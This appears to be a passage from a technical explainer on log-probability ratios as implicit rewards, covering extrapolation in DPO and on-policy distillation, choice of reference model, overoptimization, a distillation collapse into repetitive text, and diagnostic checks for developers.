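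Detecting unfamiliar text is a more modest task than rewarding responses, because the score doesn't have to measure quality. Suppose a model fine-tuned on recipes gives a long recipe a log-probability of −400 and a short chemistry answer −40. Its probabilities alone would make the chemistry look more familiar. If the base model gives them −500 and −35, the log-ratios are +100 and −5, which correctly rank the recipe as more familiar. Dividing by the base model's probability removes much of the effect of length and complexity. The log-ratio is also the natural score for deciding which of two models is the more likely source of a text. But for text unlike anything either model has seen, both log-probabilities are extrapolations, and their difference could have either sign.

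### Multiplying the log-ratio

Multiplying every score by the same factor leaves a ranking unchanged, but it changes any policy built from the scores. Let p be the fine-tuned model, q the reference and λ the factor. If a developer uses λ times the log-ratio as the reward, with a KL penalty at beta 1, the formula for the optimal policy gives

new policy(y) = q(y) × ( p(y)/q(y) )^λ / Z = p(y) × ( p(y)/q(y) )^(λ−1) / Z

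When λ is 1, the reference cancels and the result is the fine-tuned model. Values below 1 give a policy between the reference and the fine-tuned model, while values above 1 move past the fine-tuned model in the direction of fine-tuning, which is reward extrapolation.

The new policy's log-probability is λ × log p(y) − (λ − 1) × log q(y), minus a constant. If the fine-tuned model's log-probability for a response is off by e nats, the new policy's is off by λ × e nats before normalization. An error of e nats in the reference's log-probability shifts it by (λ − 1) × e nats in size, which is zero when λ is 1 and grows linearly as λ increases. The next table applies this to the two references that differ only in how often they produce D. The fine-tuned model is DPO's optimal policy for the first reference and produces D 15.8% of the time.

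| Factor λ | D's probability if the reference gives it 0.001 | D's probability if the reference gives it 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 53% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 87% |
| 2 | 95% | 99.5% |

Extrapolation is a quick way to produce more of D if D is excellent, but if fine-tuning overrated D, it makes the mistake several times as common. At a factor of 2, Z is the second moment of the ratio, and each response's probability is its share of that moment, so the responses that dominate importance-weighted averages also dominate the new policy. Errors in log-probability can be larger for long responses. If the reference's log-probability is 10 nats too low, the response becomes about 12 times too likely at a factor of 1.25 and about 150 times too likely at 1.5, before normalization.

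### Distilling beyond the teacher

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, tested extrapolation in on-policy distillation. In this method, a model called the student writes responses, and a second model called the teacher scores each token by the log of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. Training minimizes KL(student ‖ teacher). Adding and subtracting the log-probability of any third model q turns this into a familiar objective:

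maximize E[ log( teacher(y)/q(y) ) ] − KL(student ‖ q)

Ordinary distillation is therefore reinforcement learning whose reward is a log-ratio multiplied by 1, and q can be any model because it cancels. Yang and colleagues multiply the log-ratio by λ instead, so the choice of q matters.

They trained two teachers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning, one on mathematics and one on code. The original model served as both student and reference. The table shows average accuracies on four mathematics and three programming benchmarks.

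| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4% | 52.4% |
| Teacher | 46.0% | 61.2% |
| Student, factor 1 | 46.5% | 60.8% |
| Student, factor 1.25 | 48.0% | 62.1% |

At a factor of 1.25, the student beat its teacher on every benchmark. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher's mathematics average only to 46.9%, still below that of the student, which had needed 50 steps of distillation. At 1.5, training could become unstable and the scores could fall. Yang and colleagues tried no values in between, so the best factor for this model is below 1.5. They suspect that at high factors the student exploits tokens whose log-ratios are biased upward. Responses also got longer as the factor rose, which Yang and colleagues suggest may be due to length bias in the implicit reward.

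The factor of 1.25 looked best in these first experiments, and Yang and colleagues kept it fixed in later ones. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher and the student's starting point as the reference, it raised the average mathematics score of a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 23.1% to 25.4%, and that of a 4-billion-parameter student from 42.6% to 45.3%. These gains are better evidence than the earlier ones because the factor wasn't chosen using these runs.

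Their training update counts only a token's immediate score, so it applies the factor to each token separately. For long responses, this can produce a policy quite different from the one given by the formula above. When D shares its opening word with versions of A, applying a factor of 1.5 token by token gives D a probability of 46% instead of 67%.

### Which denominator?

When the teacher is larger than the student, another possible reference is the teacher's model from before reinforcement learning. The teacher's ratio to this earlier version reflects only what the later training changed, while its ratio to a smaller model reflects every difference between the two, including knowledge and style. In Yang and colleagues' tests with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and 4-billion-parameter teachers, the earlier version gave consistently better results than the smaller model. However, it takes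 more compute to run, and developers often don't have access to it.

*On-Policy Delta Distillation* (Heo, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the teacher-to-student and teacher-to-base log-ratios can have opposite signs on text that a good model would rarely write. The paper pairs a question about what happens to water when it cools from 5°C to −5°C with a wrong solution in which the water warms up and turns into steam. The teacher gave the words "into steam" a low probability, but the smaller student gave them an even lower one, so the teacher-to-student log-ratio was positive. Using it as a reward would have encouraged the mistake. The log-ratio of the teacher to its own base model was negative on the same words. This is one of only a few examples, all made by hand, but it shows that a positive log-ratio means only that the model in the denominator gave the text a lower probability than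 the model in the numerator did.

A policy that maximizes the teacher-to-base ratio with no penalty can end up choosing tokens the teacher rarely produces, because its best choice at each position is the single token with the highest ratio. Suppose the teacher gives a sensible token a probability of 0.9 and an odd one 0.002, while its base gives them 0.6 and 0.0001. The ratios are 1.5 and 20, so the policy would always choose the odd token, which the teacher picks once in 500 times. Heo and colleagues avoid this by combining the teacher-to-base signal with the ordinary teacher-to-student score. They report that the combination consistently beat ordinary distillation on mathematics, science and code.

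A KL penalty towards the student's starting point can also prevent the collapse onto one token. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, used this penalty with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In 12 teacher–student pairs, peak accuracy was higher than with ordinary distillation, and the advantage was largest when the teacher was smaller than the student. A change learned by a small model can evidently help a large one, at least within one model family and on mathematics.

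### Overoptimization without a reward model

Training against an imperfect reward tends to help at first and then do harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model in place of human judges and trained a second on its labels. They then optimized a policy against the second model's score and tracked the first model's score to see whether quality improved.

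A DPO policy is always optimal for its own implicit reward, so any error in that reward is immediately an error in the policy's behaviour. Overoptimization can therefore happen during DPO training itself, even though there is no separate reward model to exploit.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for it in DPO, IPO and SLiC, a similar method with a different loss. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven values of beta for each, and GPT-4 compared the results with the dataset's summaries. Win rates rose with the KL divergence from the reference and then fell. With a small beta, the largest models usually did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. A curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning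 fitted reasonably well:

quality = d × ( a − b × log d ), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

Here a and b are fitted constants, and quality peaks when d equals exp(a/b − 1). A simple quadratic in d fit about as well, so the fit doesn't show that this formula is the right one. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO barely overoptimized.

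The log-ratio depended too heavily on response length. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well length alone predicted a response's log-ratio, and found the strongest relationship in the smallest model and at low KL budgets. Correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimization, so length can't be the only feature that the log-ratio depended on too heavily.

The implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs was also a poor predictor of policy quality. The two had little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC, and for IPO they were related only because larger models did better on both. A policy can thus rank the dataset's pairs well and still write poor summaries, since its own summaries may be unlike the responses in those pairs.

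The implicit reward faces the same shift when it is used to label new data. Lin and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO, then ran two more rounds in which they used a reward to pick the preferred response from new ones. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with an explicit reward, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

### When the score rises and quality falls

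The problem is easier to see in distillation, because researchers can track the log-ratio score and answer accuracy separately. Bao and colleagues tracked both for 25 teacher-student pairs on mathematics. Accuracy improved in every run at first, roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the student's starting point. Some runs later lost accuracy, and the log-ratio score kept rising in all of them.

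Bao and colleagues see this as a sign of overoptimization, but a simpler explanation also fits. On the student's own responses, the average score is minus the KL divergence between student and teacher, so it also rises when a strong student becomes more like a weak teacher. The smallest teachers produced the clearest declines, which is consistent with this explanation.

That explanation doesn't account for the collapse that Cui, Yan and colleagues studied in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026). They used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher to train a 1.7-billion-parameter base model on mathematics problems. The table describes the two models' answers to competition problems.

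| Model | Correct | Reached the length limit | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The student became repetitive in a way that the teacher almost never is, even though the teacher's probabilities guided its training. The loss fell smoothly throughout, so the problem was not visible in the training curves.

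The cause was visible before training. Cui and colleagues sorted the untrained student's responses into ten groups by their average teacher-to-student log-ratio. The highest-scoring groups had the longest and most repetitive responses, and almost none of their answers were correct. In another setting, the teacher had been trained with reinforcement learning from the student's own starting model. There, the highest-scoring responses were shorter and more often correct, and distillation raised accuracy from 20.9% to 37.1%.

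Repetition probably scores well because it is easy to predict. Once a sentence has repeated several times, both models assign nearly all probability to another repetition, so each further token has a log-ratio near zero. That is a good score, because the average on the student's ordinary text is negative. *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026) explains that large positive scores are rare because the student seldom samples a response that is far more likely under the teacher than under itself, while large negative scores are frequent and have no lower limit. Most updates therefore push probabilities down, and text can gain probability merely because its score is less negative than the rest.

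The denominator in this score is the current student, which changes during training, whereas DPO's reward uses a fixed reference. The general risk is the same. A model's probabilities are most reliable on the kind of text it learned from, and a model that writes good answers may still score another model's bad ones incorrectly.

Cui and colleagues reduced the damage without changing the score, using two methods that each left fewer bad responses to be rewarded. When they ignored responses that hit the length limit, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 10.2% to 13.2%. The gain was similar with a 30-billion-parameter teacher but only half a point with an 8-billion-parameter one. Starting from a student that had already trained on good examples gave 16.4% and avoided the collapse, partly because that student was better to begin with.

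### Checks before relying on a high log-ratio

Any developer can easily repeat the sorting that Cui and colleagues did. Before training against a log-ratio, the developer can score a few thousand of the starting model's responses with it and read the highest-scoring tenth. If those responses are long, repetitive or wrong, training will probably produce more like them.

Reporting the reference log-probability beside each implicit reward also helps. Long responses always have a very low total, so each response should be compared with the reference model's own responses of similar length. If two responses both have an implicit reward of 5, but one is typical of the reference and the other is 100 nats less likely than anything it writes, the second score deserves much less trust. A developer who optimizes the score anyway could add a chi-squared penalty, which limits how much the probability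 of such responses can increase.

Unusually probable text should be checked too. In the collapsed run, the trained student's responses were highly likely under its starting model, so a filter for rare text wouldn't have removed them. The runs also had a KL penalty towards the starting model, but its coefficient was only 0.001 and it didn't prevent the collapse.

Scoring the same responses against several references shows how much their log-ratios depend on the choice of reference. Because the policy stays fixed, switching references changes a response's log-ratio by the difference between the two references' log-probabilities. A new reference that lowers one response's log-ratio by 8 nats and another's by 1 reverses their order if the first was ahead by less than 7 nats. Good choices of reference include an earlier checkpoint, a second fine-tuning run with a different random seed, and the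 base model. But agreement between closely related references is weak evidence that the log-ratio is reliable, because they probably share many errors.

To test for the weakness that Razin and colleagues found, another model can reword a sample of responses without changing their meaning. If rewording changes their log-ratios by more than the typical gap in log-ratio between a good and a bad response, the log-ratio is measuring wording more than quality.

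None of these checks shows whether a high score is deserved. That requires labels from outside the two models. The labels should cover responses from the current policy at several points within each pass through the data, because accuracy on the original preference pairs isn't enough. With 200 labelled pairs, the standard error of an accuracy estimate is at most about 3.5 percentage points. For a rare response with a very high score, even 20 direct comparisons help. At beta 1, D's log-ratio exceeds C's by 4 nats, which predicts that annotators will choose D 98% of the time. If they choose D in only 15 of 20 comparisons, the true gap is probably closer to 1.1 nats.
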